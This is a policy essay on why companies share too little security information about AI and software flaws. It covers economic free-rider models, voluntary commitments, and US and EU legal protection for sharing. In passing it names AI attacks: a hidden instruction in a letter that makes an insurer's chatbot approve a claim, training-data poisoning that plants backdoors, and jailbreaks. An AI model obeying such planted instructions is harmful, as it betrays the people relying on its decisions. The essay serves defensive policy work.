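The warning to users has no deadline in hours, which is a weakness. A vendor could file its early warning and then spend several more days deciding what to tell customers. The delay is sometimes justified, since a public warning without a workaround can attract more attackers. But users can often protect themselves before there is a patch, for example by taking a server off the internet, so the national team should ask in every case when the vendor will warn users.

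Other information reported to authorities is shared slowly. ENISA adds a flaw to the European vulnerability database once a fix is available and the manufacturer agrees. It must also write a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028. California will publish an anonymised summary each year. These reports can help lawmakers and researchers, but they come too late for an insurer that needs to know now whether its chatbot is safe.

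The Commission has to assess the platform's effectiveness by September 2028. The most useful measure would be the time between a manufacturer's first report and an affected user receiving a warning. ENISA could start collecting this data now by asking manufacturers to state in their final reports when they told their users.

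## Why companies share too little

Reporting laws cover only a small part of what companies know about flaws and attacks. If an insurer's staff spot a letter with a hidden instruction for its claims chatbot before the chatbot approves the claim, the insurer probably has no duty to tell anyone. Writing a warning would take staff time and might embarrass the company, and nearly all of the benefit would go to competing insurers.

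A company free rides when it benefits from what others share but contributes nothing. Two economic models from the early 2000s lead to quite different conclusions about how serious this problem is.

### When shared information replaces a company's own spending

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) describe two companies that each have one set of data to protect. Each decides how much to spend on security, and each passes on some fraction of what it learns from that spending. A company tries to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

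expected cost = probability of a break-in × loss from a break-in + security spending

The probability falls as the company spends more, and also as it receives more from the other company. In the simplest version of the model, shared knowledge is a perfect replacement for a company's own. Suppose two companies, A and B, would each spend 100 if they worked alone, and that sharing means passing on half of what they learn. The model then gives these results:

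| | A spends | B spends | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both share | 67 | 67 | 133 |
| Only B shares | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Both companies are equally secure in every row, so only the spending differs. Sharing saves them a third of their costs, but A saves even more by accepting B's information and giving nothing back. B then has to spend 100 again, which gives A more information to use. B has the same temptation, so both withhold and each spends 100. Gordon and colleagues prove that if companies can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

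In the model, free riding alone is enough to stop the sharing. The model leaves out the usual reasons for secrecy by assuming that nobody leaks the information, no customer leaves, and A gains nothing when somebody breaks into B.

Forcing companies to share would lower their total costs, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more secure. In one version of the model, a break-in costs 100 and each company shares three quarters of what it learns. Spending falls from 9 to 4, and the chance of a break-in falls from 10% to 5%. In another version, the chance rises from 0.185% to 0.194% because the company cuts its own spending. The company still saves money overall, but customers whose data it holds face a higher risk. Even with forced sharing, each company spends less than would be best for the two together, because it ignores how its spending benefits the other.

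To remove the temptation to withhold information, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing group charge each company for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if both shared fully and spent the best amount on security. Suppose a break-in would cost company B 100 and has a 5% chance of happening if company A shares. A would receive 5 either way and pay 100 only if the break-in happened, so it would break even on average. If A withheld information and the chance rose to 10%, A would lose 5 on average. The scheme works in theory, but the group would have to know each company's losses and how its spending affects its risk. Few companies seem likely to agree to pay for a break-in at a competitor.

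### When sharing wins customers

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers and prices. In its model, two companies with competing products first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices.

If company A shares more security information with its competitor B, news of A's break-ins is more likely to leak and drive away some of A's customers. B's customers become more confident because they expect B to learn from A. Sharing can still help A, because stronger demand leads B to charge more, and A can then raise its own price without losing as many customers to B.

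This is why competition can increase the gain from sharing. The more similar the two products are, the more a price war would hurt, and the more A benefits from anything that makes B less likely to start one. When A shares or spends more, B responds by doing more of both, provided A's spending doesn't take too many of B's customers. Larger companies gain more because they have more sales to protect.

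| | Gordon and colleagues | Gal-Or and Ghose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of shared information | Replaces the recipient's own spending | Lowers the recipient's costs and attracts customers |
| Competition between the companies | Left out | They compete on price |
| Direct cost of sharing | None | Leaks that drive customers away |
| Result if companies choose freely | No sharing | Some sharing, but less than would be best for society |

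The more hopeful result depends on customers noticing and caring. Gal-Or and Ghose show that sharing stops completely if it reduces demand for the other company's product instead of increasing it. Free riding can also return if security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's costs and makes it more willing to cut prices. This may apply to hosted models, where a provider has to run its safety filter on every request. A provider that shares a cheaper filter could help a rival undercut its prices.

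The model also assumes that companies tell the truth. Part of the gain for companies comes from higher prices, so a sharing group could leave customers worse off if its members used it to agree on prices, which is why antitrust law matters here.

### A game with eight members

In these models, sharing is mainly a one-off decision, but members of a sharing group meet repeatedly. Suppose a group has eight members. In each round, every member has one finding that would be worth 1 to each of the other seven, and sharing it means a loss of 3 to that member in staff time and risk. Each shared finding therefore gives the group a net gain of 7 − 3 = 4.

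If all eight members share, each gains 7 from the others' findings and loses 3 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 4. A member that withholds its finding still gains the 7 and loses nothing. In a single round, withholding therefore leaves a member better off by 3 whatever the others do. If all eight withhold for this reason, each gets 0.

Now suppose the group catches a withholder with probability q in each round and permanently expels anyone it catches. Let d be the weight members give to the next round compared with the present one.

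- An honest member gets 4 in every round. The total value is H = 4 + dH, so H = 4/(1 − d).
- A withholder gets 7 now and reaches the next round only if the group misses it. The total value is W = 7 + d(1 − q)W, so W = 7/(1 − d(1 − q)).

Sharing lasts only if H is at least as large as W, so 4(1 − d + dq) ≥ 7(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 3/(3 + 4q).

| Chance of catching a withholder each round | Lowest weight at which sharing lasts |
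| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

Hidden withholding is the main threat, because even fairly short-sighted members will share if everyone can see who is holding back. When the group catches only one withholder in ten, members will share only if they care about the next round almost as much as this one. At that detection rate, a 15% chance that the group will close before the next round would be enough to end the sharing, because members could then value the next round at most 85% as much as this one.

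Lowering the cost of sharing helps about as much as improving detection. Cutting that cost from 3 to 1 would lower the weight needed at a 10% detection rate from 0.88 to about 0.63. False accusations do a lot of damage. If the group also wrongly expelled 5% of its honest members each round and replaced everyone it expelled, the weight needed would rise to 0.98.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, prove that companies in a general version of this game can keep up nearly full sharing if they are patient enough and an outside body publishes ratings of how openly each one reports. The ratings can contain mistakes, as long as companies that withhold information get bad ratings more often than companies that share it. Companies can also do without the outside body by telling one another whom they suspect of withholding.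 The proof shows that such a system is possible, but not that it would work in a particular industry, because it doesn't establish how patient real companies are.

### How much companies share in practice

Research on sharing security information offers more theory than evidence. Laube and Böhme's review, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that studies often assume sharing is beneficial without testing it.

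Organisations do share threat information, contrary to the prediction that nobody will. Gillard et al. studied a platform run by Luxembourg's response team CIRCL, to which 485 organisations had contributed 39,639 threat events, or about 82 each on average. But the number of contributions doesn't show whether they contained anything new. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues found in *Helping hands* that the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 volunteer members, mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Reposting a known threat involves almost no effort or risk, so it is weak evidence that companies will share something embarrassing.

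Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. Many ISACs were new at the time, so the figures could be quite different today.

The person who decides whether to share is often an engineer, whose interests may differ from the company's. In *To share or not to share* (2019), Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues surveyed 262 members of one ISAC and found that people who expected sharing to take a lot of time and effort shared less. This finding fits the game, in which sharing is easier to sustain when it is less burdensome, but it is only a correlation. People who rarely share may overestimate the effort.

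### Labs, users and maintainers

The eight-member game fits the largest AI developers fairly well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum expect to deal with one another for years, and each has findings that the others would value. Each finding reaches only five rivals instead of seven, so with the same costs and benefits as before, the weight needed at a 10% detection rate would rise from 0.88 to 0.94. But withholding may be easier to detect in a small group, especially if members publish hashes of the model flaws they find, as Anthropic does for software flaws.

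The thousands of companies that only use AI components have almost no security information to offer in return. The insurer might discover one useful flaw in five years. A group that expelled members for staying silent would soon expel the insurer, even though sending it a warning requires almost no effort and takes nothing away from anyone else. It makes more sense to give these companies free warnings and an easy way to report the rare problem they notice. Callum McMahon, for example, was a LiteLLM user when he raised the alarm about it.

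Unpaid maintainers have the opposite problem, because they do much of the work and get little of the benefit. The game counts only the 3 units that the sharer gives up. If each finding also took a maintainer 5 units of work, the total would be 8 units for a benefit of 7, and everyone together would be better off without the report. This is very unlikely for a serious flaw, but could easily be true of the trivial ones that have kept curl's maintainers busy.

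### What AI companies promised the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to share information about risks with other companies and governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this sharing, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

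| Evidence the researchers looked for | Companies that had it |
| --- | --- |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 (100%) |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 (56%) |
| A forum that shares information on risks | 7 (44%) |
| Sharing non-public information with governments | 2 (12.5%) |

Every company got credit for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers didn't count membership as sharing with the government because they found no evidence that companies gave the consortium non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met that standard, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

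The game predicts this pattern. Joining a group takes little effort and everyone can see it, but sharing a damaging finding hurts the company that shares it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has done so. However, the study can't distinguish a company that shares nothing from one that shares in confidence, and the companies had not promised to publish proof. The evidence also predates the Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025, so it isn't a fair test of how the largest developers behave now.

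The White House created no way to check whether companies kept the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, for example of a public report after six months on what each company has done. For information sharing, a company could publish how many findings it sent to others and how quickly, without describing any of them. These figures would make it a little easier to detect when a company secretly withholds findings, though a company could still inflate the figures by sending minor ones.

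### The cost to a company's reputation

Companies often fear that admitting a problem will drive away customers or lower their share price. Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies from 2003 and 2004 that found companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. These studies are good evidence that investors dislike breaches, but weaker evidence that sharing information about them lowers a company's value. The price may fall because of the damage the breach did, and keeping quiet wouldn't prevent that fall if the news came out anyway. The studies also examined public announcements, not confidential reports to a sharing group.

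Confidential reports are risky mainly because they can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases involving CERT, the coordinator now called CERT/CC. In January 2003, the security firm Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and stopped working with CERT. Later, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. Two cases don't show how common leaks are, but they help explain why a company might share less after hearing about one.

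Reporting a problem with an AI component probably hurts a company's reputation more when the company seems to be at fault. A company that reports a malicious package it downloaded is one victim among many, but a model provider that reports a flaw in its own safeguards gives competitors something to use in their sales pitches. A sharing group could reduce the harm to model providers by publishing findings only when it can describe them as weaknesses of several models.

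### Paying members to share

One remedy is to give members more access if they contribute more. The MISP project's *Information Sharing Maturity Model* (2017) describes a score that a sharing platform can calculate automatically from each organisation's activity. The score could identify members that only download data, but it can't distinguish a member with nothing to report from one that is hiding a serious flaw. Members could also raise their scores by posting junk, and users of the US government's automated feed already struggled to find the indicators that mattered to them.

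Fees encourage sharing only if they depend on what a member shares. FS-ISAC bases its dues on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, which gives members no reason to share. In the eight-member game, a flat fee of 2 per round would make sharing slightly harder to sustain, because members would lose less if they were expelled.

Charging each member 4 per round and paying 4 for every useful finding would work better. A member that shares would still end up with 4 (7 − 3 − 4 + 4), but one that withholds would get only 3 (7 − 4). Sharing would be the better choice even in a single round, and the payments would balance if everyone shared. The group would have to judge only the findings it receives, which is much easier than detecting those that members withhold. But members would have a reason to submit trivial or invented findings, and Gordon and colleagues warn that badly designed incentives could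 even encourage breaches.

Many AI companies have also been slow to offer bug bounties. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies an average score of 34% on their commitment to encourage outside reports through bounties, and eight scored zero. Bounties also reward finders for reporting a flaw to the product's maker without giving the maker a reason to tell its rivals. Companies could improve on this by stating in their bounty rules that they will forward reports of flaws that probably affect other products.

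### Paying maintainers

Funding for open-source maintainers also has a free-rider problem. Suppose 1,000 companies rely on an open-source gateway, and each would save $500 a year if somebody had time to check reports and release fixes quickly. Together they would save $500,000, so paying a maintainer $100,000 would be well worth it. But no single company would pay $100,000 to save $500, and each would rather let the other 999 pay.

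Every company would be better off if each contributed $100. A foundation could collect the money, or a government could pay. Gekker and colleagues argue for public investment in AI security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. They focus mainly on protecting AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to the components that everyone uses.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether paying maintainers speeds up warnings. The case for trying it is still strong, because the backlog of unpatched flaws suggests that maintainers lack time more than anything else. Paying for a fixed number of hours would be better than paying per report, which would reward maintainers for splitting one flaw into several.

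### Purchasing terms and insurance

A customer can require sharing in its contract. The insurer could ask its chatbot contractor to report any compromised component within 24 hours and allow the insurer to pass the warning on. A contract doesn't help the customer detect that a supplier is withholding information, but it lets the customer claim damages if it finds out later. This works best for large buyers. The insurer may have too little bargaining power to change a model provider's standard terms, and with free software there is usually no supplier to negotiate with.

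Governments have more influence because they buy so much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments recognise effective private standards for AI agents in their purchasing requirements. Such a standard could require suppliers to share information about incidents. The terms would need to suit each supplier's role. Wang and colleagues noticed that the White House commitments failed to do this when they asked companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights.

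Insurers are unusually well placed to collect information because customers have to report a loss to get paid. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that would combine public records of AI incidents with insurers' private data. If three insurers each received a claim involving the same AI gateway, the database could reveal the connection. Insurers could also require a structured report on the cause before settling a major claim.

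Two precedents show that insurers can learn from shared losses. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The Closed Claims Project pooled data on medical malpractice and turned it into advice for doctors, which according to Trout and colleagues helped to reduce deaths sharply. But neither was designed to send a warning within hours. A claim may arrive weeks after an attack, and a near miss produces no claim.

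Most insurers also don't yet know how much AI risk they cover, because it falls under general policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their plan are public goods, which no insurer has enough reason to build alone. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, and several others work for large insurers, so they may be somewhat optimistic about what the industry can do. Their argument that insurers need the data is strong, though, because more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, and a single flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

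*Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) models two competing insurers that are required to pool their data, and raises doubts about making sharing compulsory. A regulator can check that an insurer has handed over its records, but it is much harder to check how well the insurer investigated each claim. An insurer also has less reason to investigate carefully when a competitor will get the same information for free.

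## Legal protection for companies that share

Even a company that wants to warn others may keep quiet because its lawyers are worried. Suppose the insurer finds a malicious version of LiteLLM on a build server and wants to tell FS-ISAC and the government which address received its stolen keys. The malicious versions were on PyPI for two and a half hours, so if the security team needs legal approval first, the warning could easily come too late. Ari Schwartz, a White House cybersecurity director under President Obama, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* that the necessary legal reviews can take months or years.

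In the United States, the main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA despite having the same initials. The act lets companies share information about threats with one another and with the government, and protects them legally if they follow its rules. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that sharing is voluntary and that a company that receives a warning has no duty to act on it.

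### Five legal worries

The insurer's customers or shareholders might sue over the sharing itself, or use the report in a lawsuit to show that managers knew about a weakness. The act blocks lawsuits over the sharing of a threat indicator. A company that sends information to the government also keeps any legal privilege it had, which is the right to keep certain material, such as its lawyers' advice, out of court. But the act doesn't block lawsuits over the break-in, so customers could still sue if attackers took their data because the insurer had ignored earlier warnings.

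The act limits how a regulator can use the report to punish the insurer, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). The limit applies only to the shared information, so a regulator can still act on facts it learns another way, such as from a mandatory incident report.

Journalists, competitors or attackers might use freedom-of-information law to ask the government for information that companies have shared with it. The act exempts this information from federal and state disclosure rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

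Sharing might also break a privacy law or a contract. The insurer's records may contain customers' messages, and US wiretap and electronic privacy laws restrict who may see them. The act permits sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which Mondaq describes as critical for ruling out lawsuits under those statutes. But the act leaves existing contractual obligations in place, so if the insurer has promised to keep its model provider's technical details secret, it still has to. It would do better to negotiate a clause that lets it report compromised components.

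The last worry is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from fixing prices or agreeing to limit what they sell. Regular meetings between competitors can look suspicious even when they are about security. The act exempts exchanges of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law, but it doesn't permit companies to exchange prices, customer lists or competitive plans.

### What the act protects, and on what conditions

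The act defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way to exploit one or to defeat a security control, a trick that makes a legitimate user help an attacker, or the harm an incident has caused. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. A rule that blocks the address that received the insurer's keys is one example.

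The insurer has to meet several conditions:

1. It must share for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability.
2. It must check the material first and remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.
3. It must protect indicators it receives from unauthorised access and respect the sender's lawful restrictions on their use.
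4. If it shares with the federal government, it generally needs to use a channel of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), such as Automated Indicator Sharing, to get the protection against lawsuits.

On the fourth condition, CNAS (2026), a think tank, notes that the protection is stronger for information sent through these channels, so an engineer who emails a friend at another agency may get less of it. WilmerHale adds that the act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their systems but not over operating defensive measures. A company that blocks a harmless address by mistake may therefore have to pay for the damage.

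### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress limited the act to ten years because some of its powers were controversial (Lawfare, 2025), then failed to renew it before it expired. The lapse dates below come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites the agency CISA.

| Period | Status of the act |
| --- | --- |
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
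| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force after a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Since 3 February 2026 | In force, first until 30 September and now until 11 December |

The act is therefore in force in early December 2026, but only through a temporary extension. A stopgap funding bill set the current deadline, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Another stopgap bill, introduced in the House on 8 December, would extend the act again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). If the act lapses, anything that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but the act doesn't protect anything they share afterwards.

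The obstacle to a longer renewal is a demand from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act. He wants any long-term renewal to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with information sharing. The House's annual defence bill would extend the act by ten years, but the Senate's version would not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision, arguing that AI shortens the time defenders have between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. The prospects may be better in 2027. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to take over the committee.

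### Whether sharing fell when the protection lapsed

There is little evidence that it did. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that there had not been "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

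This is one person's impression, and the alliance's members already had agreements and habits that could keep them sharing for six weeks. A company still deciding whether to join a group would be more likely to wait, and nobody would notice the warnings it didn't send. A better test would use CISA's records to compare the number and quality of reports to Automated Indicator Sharing before, during and after the first lapse.

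That programme lost most of its participants between 2020 and 2023, although the act was in force throughout, so legal protection is not enough to keep companies sharing. The protection may still have kept some companies from leaving.

In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports that several experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also described uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

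### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Companies also need a way to talk to the government privately. For nearly 20 years they had the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Groups that advise the US government normally fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings and public documents. DHS (2006) explained that an agency had to give 15 days' notice before it could close a meeting, so it might not be able to discuss an urgent threat in time. The law had exceptions, but many people thought that relying on them would invite lawsuits. DHS therefore exempted CIPAC from the law.

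In March 2025, Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC. The effect on sharing is clearer than that of the 2015 act's lapse. The oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections, according to the think tank FDD (2026). But this is only one sector, and CISA was losing staff in the same period, which also made it harder for companies to work with the agency.

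The replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. DHS established it in a notice published on 1 July 2026, which CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes at length. ANCHOR-CI will provide forums where officials and companies can review current threats, discuss possible vulnerabilities and form recommendations. CISA manages it and appoints the members. Its four types of council cover individual infrastructure sectors, threats that affect several sectors, industries, and regions. The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act because of the sensitive subject matter.

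A cross-sector council would be a suitable place to discuss a flaw in a widely used inference server, since both banks and hospitals could take part. But the makers of AI components would have to take part too, and CISA would have to appoint them.

Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* criticizes the new ANCHOR-CI notice for leaving out the liability protection that companies valued most in CIPAC. It says this protection let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory risk.

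The complaint seems partly right. FDD describes CIPAC's legal benefit as its exemption from open-meeting rules, and ANCHOR-CI has that exemption too. Closed meetings make it harder for outsiders to find material for a lawsuit, which may be why companies saw the exemption as a shield. But neither notice could give companies general immunity from lawsuits, because only Congress can do that. Without a broader law, companies at an ANCHOR-CI meeting depend mostly on the 2015 act, which covers threat indicators but not everything an executive might say about an incident. In an earlier brief, FDD (2026) asked DHS to explain how the new protections compare with CIPAC's. A short explanation of which remarks the 2015 act covers would still be useful.

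The exemption also doesn't keep records secret. If CISA holds the minutes of a closed meeting, anyone can request them under freedom-of-information law, and CISA would need another legal reason to refuse. A 2002 law may provide one, since it protects critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily submit to DHS. That law has no expiry date, so it is a useful fallback when the 2015 act lapses, but it has no antitrust exemption.

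### Whether the 2015 definitions cover AI

The act doesn't mention AI, and its definitions were written for attacks on computer systems. It defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of the system or its data. It excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service. The table applies these definitions to the problems AI companies would want to report. This is an interpretation, and a court could disagree about some of the cases.

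| What a company wants to report | Covered? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious code in an AI package | Yes | It is ordinary malware |
| Training data that an intruder altered on a lab's servers | Almost certainly | The intruder changed data without permission |
| Poisoned text on public websites, which a lab then collected | Unclear | Nobody broke into the lab, and the attacker may have been allowed to post the text |
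| A backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure software | Probably | It helps an attacker defeat security controls |
| A hidden instruction that makes the insurer's chatbot approve a claim | Probably | It changes the insurer's records without permission |
| A jailbreak that makes a model give dangerous advice | Doubtful | The model's refusals protect people outside the system, and the user may only have broken the terms of service |

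The act works best where an AI attack resembles an ordinary break-in. It is weakest for jailbreaks, which are among the findings that the largest AI developers most often have to share.

Michael Daniel thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still update them to include distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on the answers of another company's model, and he proposes a medium-term renewal to give Congress time to do so. Lawfare preferred a simple renewal in 2025 because time was short. The two positions are compatible because Congress could renew the act now and change the definitions later. But companies' lawyers have to decide today, and a good argument that the definitions apply gives them little reassurance when they can avoid all risk by refusing to share.

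The condition about personal information is also harder to meet for AI. A file hash contains nothing personal, but the evidence for a jailbreak is often a conversation, and the user may have mentioned their health or employer. Companies could reduce this problem by writing a new prompt that triggers the same flaw and sharing that instead.

### The case for an AI safe harbour

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that AI developers need explicit legal protection when they share security information. They are concerned with attackers who secretly change how a model behaves, and they cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Many labs collect text from the same public websites, so a lab that finds such documents could help the others a great deal by sending them a list.

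Banerjee and Aarne point out that existing antitrust safe harbours may not cover such a message. They want DHS to create a safe harbour for attacks specific to machine learning, as part of the planned AI-ISAC, and to state that reports of these attacks are not "competitively sensitive business information". They note that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lacks this kind of legal protection.

The worry is reasonable because a report about poisoned data can reveal commercially valuable information. A lab that names the websites where it found the poisoned documents also reveals where it gets its training data. Competitors could learn even more from a detailed report about how the lab filters its data.

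The proposal has two difficulties. First, DHS can say how it interprets the law, but it can't stop the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a private plaintiff from bringing an antitrust case. A reliable exemption would have to come from Congress. Second, members of the Forum have been exchanging jailbreaks and other findings since 2025 without an exemption, which suggests that the current legal uncertainty doesn't stop the largest companies from sharing. It may still limit what they share, and smaller developers with fewer lawyers may not share at all.

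### Antitrust: an exemption or guidance

The Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement in April 2014 that properly designed sharing of ordinary cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually very technical and quite different from information about prices or business plans. The statement built on a letter from 2000, in which the Justice Department told an electricity research group that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange security information.

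The same reasoning applies to most AI findings, since the text of a jailbreak or the hash of a backdoored model doesn't reveal a company's future prices. But guidance gives less certainty than a law, because it doesn't bind the courts and agencies can withdraw it. These two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

Private plaintiffs can also sue, regardless of the agencies' views. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety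 work did not need to wait for one.

The case is about the pace of development, which is a much more central concern of antitrust law than a warning about a malicious package. The 2015 act would not protect an agreement to slow down, and a ruling against the companies would not make it illegal to share the hash of a malicious file. The lawsuit could still discourage sharing, because a cautious lawyer may advise a company to avoid any private meeting with the other defendants until the case ends.

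Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker than an exemption, and the agencies can revise it as they learn which exchanges cause problems. The Frontier Model Forum has asked for clear guidance. As the electricity group did, it could also describe its sharing rules to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge them.

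There is a good case for using both agency guidance and legislation to protect the sharing of technical findings. The agencies could extend the 2014 statement to AI within months. Congress could then add poisoned data, backdoors and jailbreaks to the 2015 act's definitions, so that its existing antitrust exemption would cover them. This change would be much narrower than a general exemption for "AI safety" and would not cover talks about when to release a model.

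### The case against broad immunity

The strongest reason to keep the protection narrow is that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful. Suppose the maker of an AI gateway could remove a weakness for $300,000. If it doesn't, there is a 5% chance of a break-in that would cost its customers $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000. A maker that has to compensate its customers will pay for the fix, but one that could escape all liability by reporting the break-in afterwards would save $300,000 by leaving the weakness in place.

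Immunity for the act of sharing doesn't have this effect, because customers can still sue over the weakness itself. Some companies will want more protection, since a frank report may help customers win those lawsuits. A fair compromise is to prevent plaintiffs from using the report as evidence while letting them prove the same facts from other sources. The aviation reporting system has a similar rule for penalties.

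Immunity could also protect collusion. A group of AI developers might start by discussing jailbreaks, move on to how long each company needs to fix them, and end up agreeing on release dates. A neutral host could reduce this risk by accepting only technical reports and keeping a record that the antitrust agencies can inspect.

In 2015 the main objection to the act was that companies might pass personal data to the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent reviews have not found personal information shared in violation of the act, and GAO reports that agencies met the act's requirements for removing such data. But these results come from a system that mostly carries addresses and hashes, so they are weaker evidence of how safely companies would share people's conversations with chatbots.

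### How the EU does it

The European Union has no single law like the 2015 act. Its NIS2 directive requires member countries to ensure that companies can voluntarily exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and near misses. A separate law allows financial companies to share threat information within trusted groups. Under data protection law, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, as long as the company uses no more than it needs. Under both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities doesn't by itself increase a company's liability.

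In the EU, competition law still applies in full, and companies have to judge for themselves whether an exchange is legal. The European Commission's guidelines help them do this but don't exempt them from the law. European companies therefore have weaker protection than American ones, though theirs isn't at risk of expiring every few months. An AI developer that shares findings on both sides of the Atlantic has to comply with both systems. Even if American law fully protected the sharing, the developer's lawyers would still have to review what it sends to a European competitor such as Mistral.
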